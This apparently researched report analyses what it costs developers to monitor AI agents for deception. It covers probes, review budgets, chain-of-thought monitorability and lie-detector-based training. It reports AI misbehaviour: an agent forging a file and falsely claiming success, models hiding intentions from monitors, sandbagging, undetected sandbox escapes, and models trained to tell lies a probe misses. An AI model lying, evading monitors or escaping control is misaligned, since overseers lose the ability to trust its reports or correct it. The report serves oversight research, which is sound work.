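A monitor may have more time to catch deception than misuse. A false report does no harm until someone relies on it, so a developer could let an agent work under an asynchronous monitor and hold back only its final report until the check finishes. A one-minute wait matters little after an hour of work, though it would be intolerable in a chat. Holding the report would not help if the agent had already deceived someone during the session, such as by sending a customer a false statement.

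### What carries over to deception

A linear probe does the same arithmetic whatever it detects, so it should use about as much compute and add about as much delay for deception as for misuse. The cascade formula also applies to deception, but e and m2 could both be larger.

The second stage is likely to need more compute when the monitor is looking for deception. A classifier can usually recognise weapon-making instructions from the exchange alone, but a deception monitor has to compare the agent's claims with the rest of its record and may have to rerun tests. The table applies the cascade formula to three readers, leaving out the probe's compute, which is small.

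| Share of sessions escalated | Reader costs a quarter as much as the session | Reader costs as much as the session | Reader costs four times as much as the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| 5.5% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 80% |

Anthropic's weapons classifier is close to the 1.4% entry. If a deception probe escalated the same share of sessions to an investigator that used four times the session's compute, the overhead would be 22%. The later stages do very different work, so Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% do not show that either company's cascade is more efficient.

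The share of cases escalated depends on the probe's accuracy, and there are reasons to doubt that accuracy at detecting misuse carries over to deception. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the prompts, which arrive before the model has had a chance to lie. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million passages that a language model had labelled by applying a written policy. Deception would be harder to label this way, because the labeller needs to know what the monitored model's own information indicated.

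The adversary also differs, because in a misuse test a user tries to get past the probe with a cleverly written prompt, while a deceptive model produces both the lie and the activations that the probe reads. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model trying to evade it, especially if developers also used the probe's scores in training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test their probes even against users deliberately trying to fool them.

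A probe can also score well on a research test and still be useless as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Given one attempt in which the agent obeyed and one in which it did not, the probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The test was small, and other probes in the same study did much better.

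McKenzie and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither is accurate enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that a probe can be a useful first stage.

In that role, the probe's misses matter more than its false alarms, because a deceptive session that gets a low score never reaches the second stage, however capable that stage is. The developer can catch more lies by lowering the threshold, but this increases e. If catching enough of them meant escalating 40% of sessions to a reader as expensive as the model itself, the overhead would be 40%, even with an almost free probe.

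## Missed lies, false alarms and the cost of human review

A flag from a monitor costs little until a person has to read the session behind it. A stricter threshold means fewer flags but more missed lies. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* scored 0.979 out of 1 on AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy across all thresholds, but it caught fewer than one in five lies at its strictest setting.

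### High accuracy, few lies caught

*AgentDecept* tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task included some pressure to mislead the user, such as a corrupted file or an order from someone in authority. One agent, unable to forward a return label, wrote its own text file under the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. Among the runs it could decide, an automated judge found deception rates ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then tested the probe on 332 sessions by Gemini models, 37 of which contained an explicit false claim.

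AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive session scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a developer can usually afford human review only at rates of a few percent or less. Suppose that 2% of honest sessions score above every lie and the other 98% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe catches none of the lies.

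*AgentDecept*'s probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive sessions at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. With so few cases, the detection rates are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 10% to 34% at the 1% false positive rate and 41% to 71% at 2%. The probe scores a session by its single most suspicious token, so one odd phrase can flag an honest session.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

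Some of the lies a probe is used to detect will differ from those in its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, each on the difference between a model's activations under an honest instruction and a dishonest one. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' accuracy.

No single wording worked best on all ten test sets. The standard wording gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. In synthetic tests where they specified the kind of lie in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 kinds. The standard probe also raised false alarms on fiction and on a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

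A developer could run several specialised probes at once, but each would add false alarms. *AgentDecept* combined its falsification probe with one for concealment and one for evasive wording. At the 2% setting, the combination caught 14 of 39 deceptive sessions, while the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on these other kinds of deception scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activations contained the relevant information, but the original probe had learned cues specific to role-playing. The experiment used one small model, but it suggests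 that developers will have to pay for new labelled examples when the kinds of lies change.

Lies that a model learns in training may be harder still to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief and deny it when asked. They measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. Guessing at random would score 0.5. One established type of probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested but only 0.52 on the trained lies. The researchers also found that earlier work on this type of probe had set its threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error reduced the detection rate at 1% false positives from at least 96% to 73.2%.

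More training data seems to help. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and accuracy was still rising at that size. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of sabotage tasks. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, a probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 for five and lower for the other three. The researchers used the test data to set the threshold for the sabotage tests at a 1% false positive rate, but a developer has to set it beforehand. The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

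More capable models may also be easier to monitor. Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models. They did not test whether the same holds for lies learned in training.

### The price of each lie caught

The table returns to the earlier example of a million sessions, 1,000 of them deceptive, but assumes that each review costs $25 and that reviewers recognise every lie. It uses the detection and false positive rates from *AgentDecept* and, for now, treats the false positive rates as if they applied to whole sessions.

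| False positive rate | Lies caught | Sessions reviewed | Cost of review | Cost per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 10,179 | $254,475 | $1,346 |
| 2% | 568 | 20,548 | $513,700 | $904 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50,950 | $1,273,750 | $1,274 |

At the 2% setting, reviewers read 19,980 honest sessions to find 568 deceptive ones, so about 35 of every 36 sessions they review are honest. Each lie caught costs more at the 1% setting, because moving from 2% to 1% reduces the number of lies caught by a larger percentage than it reduces the bill.

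The cost of catching each additional lie is more useful for choosing a threshold. Going from 1% to 2% catches 379 more lies at $684 each, and going from 2% to 5% catches another 432 at $1,759 each. Of these three settings, a developer that values catching a lie at $1,000 should choose 2%, and one that values it at $2,000 should choose 5%.

In general, if h is the cost of one review and b the share of sessions that are deceptive,

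cost per lie caught = h × [1 + ((1 − b) / b) × (FPR / TPR)]

The term added to 1 is the number of honest sessions people review for each lie they catch. The cost per lie caught also depends on the detection rate. At a 1% false positive rate, Cooney and colleagues' correction of the detection rate from 96% to 73.2% raises that cost from $285 to $366. If a probe caught only 5% of lies, as a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would imply at the same false positive rate, each lie caught would cost about $5,000.

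### Traffic, rarity and session length

Review costs grow in proportion to traffic, so the cost per lie caught at the 2% setting stays at $904 regardless of the number of sessions.

This assumes that the developer hires more reviewers as traffic grows. In practice, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), review capacity determines the false positive rate that a monitor can run at. Suppose traffic doubles to two million sessions and the staff can still review only about 20,500. The developer then has to lower the false positive rate to 1%, and the probe catches 378 lies, down from 568 when there were half as many to find.

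When deception is rarer, the total cost of review barely changes, but the cost per lie caught rises sharply. If only 0.01% of sessions are deceptive, review at the 2% setting still costs about $501,000, because nearly all the flags were already false alarms. The probe catches about 57 lies, at $8,827 each. A developer that makes its model deceive one-tenth as often will therefore pay almost ten times as much for each lie it catches.

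Computer security teams already work with very rare events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If people reviewed every alert at $25 each, finding one linked to an attack would cost about $250,000.

Session length matters too, since *AgentDecept*'s false positive rates are really per turn. Over n independent turns, each with probability q of a false alarm, the share of honest sessions flagged is

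1 − (1 − q)^n

*AgentDecept*'s sessions averaged 16 turns. By the formula, a false alarm rate of 2% per turn would flag 27.6% of honest sessions, which means about 276,500 reviews per million sessions. The cost of review would rise from $513,700 to $6.9 million, or about $12,170 for each lie caught. The real figures would be lower if false alarms cluster in certain sessions, as they probably do. To keep the false alarm rate for whole sessions at 2%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.13% per turn, and the probe already missed four fifths of the lies at 1%.

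Longer sessions also take longer to review. As long as false alarms are rare, doubling the length of every session nearly doubles the number of flags and may double the time needed to review each one, so the cost of review could almost quadruple.

### Review time and tired reviewers

The $25 pays for half an hour from a reviewer who costs $50 an hour, or about six minutes from an employee who costs $500,000 a year. Six minutes may be nearly enough for simple work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice agent.

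Checking an agent's research takes much longer. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people spent 90 minutes of active work on each project, starting from two AI-written audits and with no limit on computing for their own experiments. At $50 an hour, each review would cost $75 before computing, which would triple every cost in the table. The auditors still struggled to find the sabotage. If reviewers recognise only half of the lies they read, the cost of each lie found doubles.

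Reviewers may also become less careful as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with every case and begins to approve cases without really checking them. In the model, a system that sends people more cases can be less safe than one that sends fewer. The evidence comes from a simulation on scored data, with no human subjects.

The table shows how much reviewer fatigue it would take to produce that result. Moving from the 1% setting to 2% triples the number of lies that reach reviewers, so the developer finds fewer lies only if reviewers' accuracy falls below a third of its earlier level. Moving from 2% to 5% increases the workload about 2.5 times, and a smaller drop in accuracy, to below 57% of its earlier level, is enough for the developer to find fewer lies.

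### When AI systems do the reviewing

Large developers already use AI systems for most of this reading. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated systems filter and summarise these flags, and people review about 50. At 90 minutes per transcript, reviewing all 100,000 would require about 3,750 full-time staff, compared with two for the 50.

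Automated review can cost far less than $25. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in test tasks, for an average of about $0.60 per task. Investigating an agent's session could cost more, especially if the investigator has to rerun the agent's work. Even at $0.60, investigating all one million sessions would cost $600,000, more than human review of the sessions flagged at the 2% setting.

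Automated reviewers also raise many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that AI overseers rejected 39% of correct work and missed 1.4% of flawed work when they saw no record of how the work was done. A detailed record eliminated the misses but raised false alarms to 60%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points, at almost no cost.

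Even such an error-prone reviewer could save money if it screened the probe's flags before the human staff saw them. Suppose it costs $0.60 per session and has the error rates that *Beyond Accuracy* measured without a record. Investigating the 20,548 sessions flagged at the 2% setting would cost about $12,300. The reviewer would send about 8,350 of them to the human staff, including 560 of the 568 lies, and human review of these would cost about $209,000. Each lie caught would then cost $395 instead of $904. The saving may be smaller in practice, because honest sessions that the probe wrongly flagged may look suspicious to a second reviewer too.

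The developer could also spend the saving on catching more lies. At the 5% setting, the same arrangement catches 986 of the 1,000 lies for about $542,000, slightly more than the $513,700 it would cost for people alone to catch 568.

Removing human reviewers would cut the cost to about $22 per lie, but the automated reviewer would then wrongly flag about 7,800 honest sessions as deceptive, 14 for every lie it caught. If the developer rejects the work in those sessions, users will face delays and repeated work.

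People who remain in the process may also defer to the AI systems that prepare their cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people making research decisions chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary could likewise repeat the investigator's mistake, and the developer would then be paying for a review that provides no independent check.

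Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers report how much misconduct the whole review process catches, including the human stage. One way to measure this is to plant known cases and count how many the reviewers recognise. If the reviewers can check 50 cases a week, five planted cases would use a tenth of that week's capacity.

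## The cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable

A tool log may show a reviewer that a test failed, but often only the chain of thought shows whether the agent noticed the failure before it reported success, and so whether the report was a lie or an honest mistake. Developers can lose this evidence as they make models more capable. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep it.

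### Two kinds of monitorability tax

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers used the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer gives up in training to keep a model's reasoning informative. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, the developer could penalise that reasoning directly, but the researchers found that this can teach the model to hide its intent and go on cheating. A developer that wants informative reasoning therefore leaves the chain of thought out of the reward and forgoes any performance the direct training would have gained. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI aims to follow this policy. Reaching the same performance by other means would take extra training, and no developer appears to have published an estimate of what that would cost.

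OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) uses the term for a different cost. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. This cost grows with every session, while the cost in training arises once per model.

### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

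Monitorability, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, is the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's December 2025 study narrows this to something testable, which is how well a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. It has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, in three designs:

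- in intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer;
- in process tests, a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took;
- in outcome tests, researchers can verify a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor must predict it.

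The study scores monitors by g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. In its basic form,

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that correctly classifies 90% of the bad cases and 90% of the good cases scores 0.81.

The score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to a review budget. A monitor that catches 90% of lies with a 5% false positive rate scores 0.855, while one that catches 50% with a 0.1% false positive rate scores only 0.50. But in a million sessions, 1,000 of which contain lies, the first monitor sends nearly 50,000 honest sessions to reviewers and the second about 1,000.

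Intervention tests also take a lot of compute, because a model's answers vary from run to run. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Guan and colleagues found that the original scoring method kept many problems on which the change had made no real difference. Late in one reinforcement learning run, the model was hardly sandbagging, but this error made sandbagging appear harder to detect. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to select problems and the rest to score them. Without the correction, a developer might have paid to fix a decline in detection that had not happened.

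A chain of thought can be readable without recording every step. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. The developer only has to preserve enough reasoning for a monitor to judge the behaviour in question, which should cost less than producing a complete account of the model's computation.

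By this measure, OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models of late 2025 fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The main exception was a test of sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), where monitorability was very low.

### Trading compute for readable reasoning

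OpenAI measured the tradeoff between compute and monitorability by training a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, then tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model reasoning at length could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model reasoning briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, which a monitor that reads text cannot see.

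Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model solves a task with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a 25-billion-parameter model needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per parameter per token, the larger model uses 200 trillion operations and the smaller one uses 400 trillion.

| Choice | Reasoning tokens | Operations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 200 trillion |
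| Large model, longer reasoning | 2,000 | 400 trillion |
| Small model, long reasoning | 8,000 | 400 trillion |

Moving from the first row to the last doubles the compute and leaves capability unchanged. But a developer willing to use 400 trillion operations could also let the large model reason for longer, which would probably make it more accurate. Compared with that option, the small model uses the same compute but is probably less capable. OpenAI describes the tax both as extra compute and as lost capability, and found the loss of capability to be small.

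The user may also wait longer. If the small model produces tokens three times as fast as the large one, its 8,000 tokens still take about 2.7 times as long as the large model's 1,000. OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model noticeably departed from the pattern of the others, so the estimated trade-off is uncertain. The capability tests covered much the same fields as the training, and a small model might do worse on unfamiliar work.

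The tax could easily cost more than the monitor. In the earlier example, monitoring cost 5 cents a session, or 20% of the inference cost if inference costs 25 cents. Doubling the inference and keeping monitoring at 20% of its cost would add 30 cents a session, or $300,000 for a million sessions. If the more readable reasoning raised the number of lies caught from 500 to 800 out of 1,000, each additional lie caught would cost $1,000 before human review. Loosening the probe's threshold in the earlier example cost between $684 and $1,759 for each additional lie caught, so paying the tax would be a reasonable alternative at these prices.

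Keeping reasoning readable will cost more if large models come to need less written reasoning. Suppose a newer 100-billion-parameter model solves the same task with 250 tokens, or 50 trillion operations. The small model now uses eight times as much compute as the large one, up from twice as much. If using the small model still catches 300 more lies, catching each extra lie costs $1,750. Better small models would lower the cost again. On the hardest tasks, however, smaller models may be unable to match the large one, no matter how long they reason, and a developer that used one would have to give up capability.

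Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, since every token costs money and makes users wait. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability. It found no material decline in monitorability over two of its large training runs, but did not rule one out at larger scales.

### Follow-up questions and better monitors

A developer can sometimes get more evidence without changing the model. OpenAI tried asking a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while keeping its original reasoning in context. This improved monitorability on average across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Asking repeatedly helped more. The gain was smaller when the monitor could read the model's reply to the question but not the reasoning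 behind it, so a deployer without access to the reasoning would benefit less. OpenAI called these results preliminary.

Follow-up questions cost much less than switching models because the developer can limit them to doubtful sessions. If a probe flags 5.5% of sessions, and each of three questions uses a tenth of the session's compute, the questions add 1.65% to inference costs. They can't catch a lie in a session that the probe didn't flag.

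OpenAI also compared several models as monitors of GPT-5 Thinking. The larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they had more compute for each judgement. The improvement from extra compute is encouraging for a developer that trusts an older, weaker model more than the new one it has to oversee. In a test on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, extra compute improved detection more when the monitor could read the chain of thought.

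### Newer models write less down

A chain of thought stops being good evidence if the model can do the work without it or can choose what to leave out. Researchers call the second ability controllability, and they measure it by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. A model that can leave out a word on request might also be able to leave an incriminating plan out of its reasoning.

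Earlier in 2026, reassuring evidence suggested that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks and found success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% at following instructions about their reasoning. Models often wrote that they were breaking an instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the rates only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as reasoning grew longer, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

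By September the rate was much higher. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing chains of similar length matters because short ones are easier to control and Astra writes shorter ones. In its own test before Astra's release, AISI measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though control still declined over long stretches of reasoning.

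Astra can also solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI tests this with competition mathematics, measuring how long a strong student would need for the hardest problems that a model solves half the time with no written reasoning. In the system card, the result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI's December figures, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, were about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the earlier models tested. AISI cautioned in September that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

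These abilities show only that a model could leave evidence out. OpenAI tested whether evidence was actually missing by having Sol monitor both models on the evaluations from December 2025. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra more often wrote very little or nothing. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others, including a test of destructive actions. More reasoning effort could therefore recover part of the lost evidence, but would require more inference.

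Astra's actions, however, revealed more than Sol's. In some tests, Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better because it hid stolen figures in a conspicuous place, while Sol hid them more subtly. With access to the full record, monitors still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

When researchers told Astra to evade monitors, it was much better than Sol at keeping its intentions out of its reasoning, and it could deliberately underperform without being reliably detected. Monitors with the full record still caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts in most tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. Many lies to users need little reasoning, such as a false claim that a test passed.

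Other models show a similar trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

In one AISI experiment, monitors saw only a model's actions as it tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitors caught almost every escape that needed the most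 complex steps. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on monitoring actions when a model's reasoning is unavailable.

OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to work without written reasoning to better pretraining, which improves text prediction, and to some changes in architecture. The paper also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the small open model earlier in the year, so the effect probably depends on the model and its training. OpenAI draws its conclusion even though it calls both abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling the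 chain of thought, imperfect proxies for monitorability.

### Why the same overhead may catch fewer lies

A developer could keep its monitoring overhead at 20%, as OpenAI estimated in August, and still catch fewer lies with each new model. Let r be the share of deceptive sessions whose record contains enough evidence to recognise the lie, and d the share of those that the monitor flags. Leaving out lucky guesses,

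TPR = r d

Here r is the share of lies that the available evidence reveals, and d is the share of those that the monitor catches. More monitoring compute can raise d, but it can raise r only if the developer uses it to gather new evidence, for instance through follow-up questions. If r is 0.9 and d is 0.8, the monitor catches 720 of 1,000 lies, and $50,000 of monitoring compute comes to $69 per lie caught. If r falls to 0.6, the same spending catches 480 lies at $104 each. Even a perfect monitor would then catch only 600, so further reading of the same evidence could not restore the earlier result.

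The monitoring budget may shrink too. In the earlier illustration, the newer large model used a quarter of the tokens, which would cut inference from 25 cents a session to about 6. At an overhead of 20%, the developer would have just over 1 cent to monitor each session, instead of 5 cents, although a lie could do as much harm as before. A percentage of compute is therefore a poor target for oversight when models are using fewer tokens to reason.

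How far r falls depends on the kind of lie. If an agent claims a test passed but the log records a failure, the contradiction stays in the record even when the chain of thought is empty. Sandbagging is much harder to recognise without the reasoning, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

The remaining text may also take longer to read. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and more often includes phrases whose meaning is unclear. Outside reviewers usually receive only a summary of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing when AISI ran long simulated cyberattack tasks through OpenAI's API. A deployer that pays for its own monitor could get much less from it than OpenAI gets from the same compute.

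Lower monitorability also makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misconduct as Sol. OpenAI's other tests support the view that Astra behaves better, but flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much of it. A developer that cut its review staff because of the fall would save money either way, but it would need planted cases or some other independent check to know whether the cut was safe.

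OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not give the limit. If a future model exceeded it, OpenAI would have to hold that model back, retrain it or run it with more written reasoning. Keeping the reasoning readable could then cost far more than the monitors.

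## Experiments and prices for honesty labels

A developer that avoids rewarding lies in training has fewer to monitor, but cheap labels can reward a confident lie over a truthful answer that admits a problem.

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 such cases. In one, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant has a log showing that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. In the truthful answer, the assistant reports the incident. In the deceptive one, it denies that there were any incidents and adds that usage is up 12%. A labeller who hasn't seen the log has no reason to prefer the truthful answer and may well like the cheerful one better.

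Buying more cheap labels does not help, because their errors all favour convincing lies. With more data, the reward model only learns that preference more precisely.

### How SOLiD divides the work

Cundy and Gleave's method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), reserves experts for the answers most likely to be lies:

1. Experts label a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive.
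2. The developer trains a probe on the model's activations for those responses.
3. The probe scores all the other responses. Experts judge the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined labels.
5. The main model learns from the reward model's scores.

The probe affects the main model only through the labels. Penalising a model whenever a detector flags it is more direct and can teach the model to hide its lies, as can penalising its chain of thought.

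The experiments simulate the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it flags. The chance that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth is

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

For an undetected lie this is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which gives the 73% mentioned earlier. For a detected lie it is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(1)), or about 12%. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for detected lies, but its own rewards give 12%.)

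If the probe catches a share t of lies, a lie beats the truth in 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t) of comparisons. This falls below half once t passes about 38%. With a probe that catches 70% of lies, lies win only 30% of comparisons, so a model that lied indiscriminately would do worse than an honest one. But a model that learned to tell only the lies the probe misses would win 73% of comparisons.

### When training teaches evasion

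In some of Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models learned to tell lies that the probe missed. The outcome depended partly on whether training was on-policy, meaning that the model writes new answers as it trains and receives a score for each. This lets a model learn by trial and error which lies go unpunished. When the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained on-policy deceived in over 85% of their responses, and nearly all of these lies evaded the probe used in training.

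One test question was whether outside auditors had verified a company's environmental record, which was invented, according to the assistant's log. The probe gave a plain "yes" a probability above 0.9999 of being a lie. A model trained against the probe replied that the goals belonged to the company's "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, and the probe gave that answer a probability of 0.00064.

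A more accurate probe prevented most of this. When the probe caught 95% of lies, the resulting model lied in 8% of responses, compared with 93% when the probe caught 57%. But catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful responses, each of which an expert has to read. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 91% at a rate of 1%, but to catch more than 99% it had to flag over 10% of truthful responses.

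Developers can also penalise a model for drifting from an honest reference model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies. Off-policy training, which uses answers written in advance, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Both approaches restrict how much the model can learn from its own attempts, so they may reduce its capability. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, since developers have been training reasoning models with weaker and weaker penalties.

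In the experiments, a more powerful reward model also made evasion more likely. It learned the difference between detected and undetected lies from fewer examples, so the probe had to catch more lies to keep the main model honest. If larger models also learn the difference faster, the method could fail on the models where developers need it most.

### Larger models and fewer expert labels

The evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) applied SOLiD to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and to smaller Qwen models, allowing each to drift about equally far from its reference model. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The larger reward models learned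 the preference for undetected lies better, but the larger main models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, which outweighed this effect.

Even at 14%, about one response in seven contains an undetected lie. Every DolusChat prompt gives the model something to hide, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. The study also counts a lie as detected only if the probe's score exceeds 99.9%, so a developer could catch some of the remaining lies by lowering the threshold. The trend seems reliable when the probe catches at least 80% of lies, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run.

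Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version in which the developer gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without asking an expert, so experts label only the examples that train the probe. This change did not significantly increase deception. With probes that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% in both versions.

SOLiD-Defer also penalises every truthful response that the probe flags by mistake. In a preliminary test in 2025, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again once the probe caught more than 90% of lies and false positives became common. This did not happen in the larger study, even with false positive rates up to about 50%. Neither study measured how useful the answers were. Experts and cheap labellers normally also judge which of two honest answers is better, and a developer that automatically rejects flagged answers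 loses that information.

False positives rose sharply when the probe's training examples differed from the responses it had to screen.

| Examples used to train the probe | Responses screened | Share of lies caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | DolusChat, models above 1 billion parameters | 90% | Below 3% |
| MASK, another honesty dataset | DolusChat, Qwen models | 90% | Over 30% |
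| MASK | DolusChat, a model with 8 billion parameters | 99% | Up to about 50% |
| Answers written by other models | The model's own answers, 8 billion parameters | High settings | Over 50% |

The last case can easily occur, because a developer may collect known lies from other models and then use the probe on its own model. Undetected deception stayed close to its usual level after most of these changes, so the mismatch mainly raised the cost of expert labels.

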